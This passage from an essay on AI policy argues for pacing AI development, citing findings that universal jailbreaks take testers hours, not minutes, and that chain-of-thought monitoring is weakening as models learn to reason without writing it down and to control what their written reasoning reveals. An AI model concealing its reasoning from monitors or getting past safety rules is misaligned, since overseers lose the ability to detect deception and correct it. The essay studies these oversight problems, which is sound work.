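Some evidence supports this. Amodei argues that researchers learn far more about alignment from today's models than they did from those of 2023, and some protective measures have improved measurably. The UK government said that its testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system. The improvement also reflects progress in stopping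 misuse, which developers can make without understanding why a model behaves as it does.

One of the main sources of that understanding may be weakening. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of deception or dangerous plans. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening in the frontier models the institute tested before release. The institute had warned in May that this was likely. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

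OpenAI's research suggests that developers who scale up a model to make it more capable should expect to see less of how it works. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but both suggest that monitoring becomes harder.

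Developers may be able to replace what they lose with other methods, such as watching a model's actions, examining its internal signals or designing it to reason openly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that people do not yet understand their limits well. The evidence therefore shows that understanding of AI does not rise automatically with capability, though not that it is falling overall. Understanding of a chemical might rise automatically, because the chemical stays the same while scientists study it.

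The speed of change matters too. Suppose researchers halve what they don't know about AI every six months, but each new model makes half of their knowledge obsolete. If *q* is the fraction of their ignorance that remains after they study one model, the share still unknown just before each new model arrives settles at 0.5*q* / (1 − 0.5*q*).

| Time researchers need to halve their ignorance | New model every 3 months | New model every 12 months |
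|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% unknown | 14% unknown |
| 12 months, because models are harder to read | 73% unknown | 33% unknown |

The numbers are invented, but they show why AI could still be poorly understood after decades of use. Under these assumptions, researchers never get past the figures in the middle column while new models arrive every three months, however long they wait, but they do if new models arrive more slowly. This argument for pacing doesn't depend on knowing how dangerous AI is, but it does assume that researchers would use the extra time to study each model.

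*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) reaches a related result with a formal model. In the model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which they cannot undo, and by waiting. A firm that wants to scale faster than is good for society may know things the regulator doesn't. The policy with the best guaranteed outcome is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A firm that chooses to go slower than the cap does no harm, because it is waiting for information that would also benefit society. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway.

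That result comes closer to a theoretical case for pacing than the adoption models of Acemoglu and Lensman or Gans do, because it can apply to development as well as use. However, it concerns a single firm and assumes the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced. With rival developers in different countries, a regulator might hold one back only for another to take its place.

### Less time between knowing and acting

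Governments had decades to act on leaded petrol after they knew enough about it and before it was too late. With AI, recursive self-improvement might shrink that period to months. Suppose a secret project needs three doublings of capability to gain a decisive advantage. That would take a year if capability doubled every four months, but only three months if it doubled every month. Governments that needed six months to detect the project and respond would be in time only at the slower pace.

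*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this reasoning to treaties and finds that mutual restraint holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In one plan it examines, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. AI could already do much of the research by the start of that pause, so a country that cheated could advance quickly. An earlier pause would give each side more time to respond, but it would have to begin with weaker evidence of danger.

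Self-improvement might also speed up safety research. In the example above, only the ratio between the two times matters. If AI let researchers study models twice as fast while new models arrived twice as often, the share they didn't understand would stay the same. Laboratories might then keep up with their own models while legislatures and treaty inspectors, who work at the same speed as before, fell further behind.

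Companies can also advance capability without deploying anything. Nuclear engineers learned to build cheaper reactors mainly by building more of them, so opposition to new plants also slowed the technology's development. Korzekwa is unsure whether limits on AI deployment would slow AI development in the same way. They would probably slow it less, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, October 2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

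Keeping a model in-house makes it easier to control, because almost nobody outside the company depends on it yet. But it worsens the other half of the dilemma, the lack of information, because the public gains no experience of the model and outsiders learn only what its developer tells them. The people who know enough to act are then the ones who would lose most by stopping. The US government was in a similar position with the supersonic airliner, when one agency both ran the programme and judged its progress, but Congress could still refuse to fund it.

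In AI, the money comes from customers, which limits how long a company can keep its best models to itself. The company has tens of billions of dollars due each year, so it has to sell those models unless investors cover the shortfall or older models bring in enough revenue. A rule that only delayed releases would therefore put some financial pressure on development. This pressure would be weakest on the richest companies, which can afford to use a powerful model privately for the longest time.
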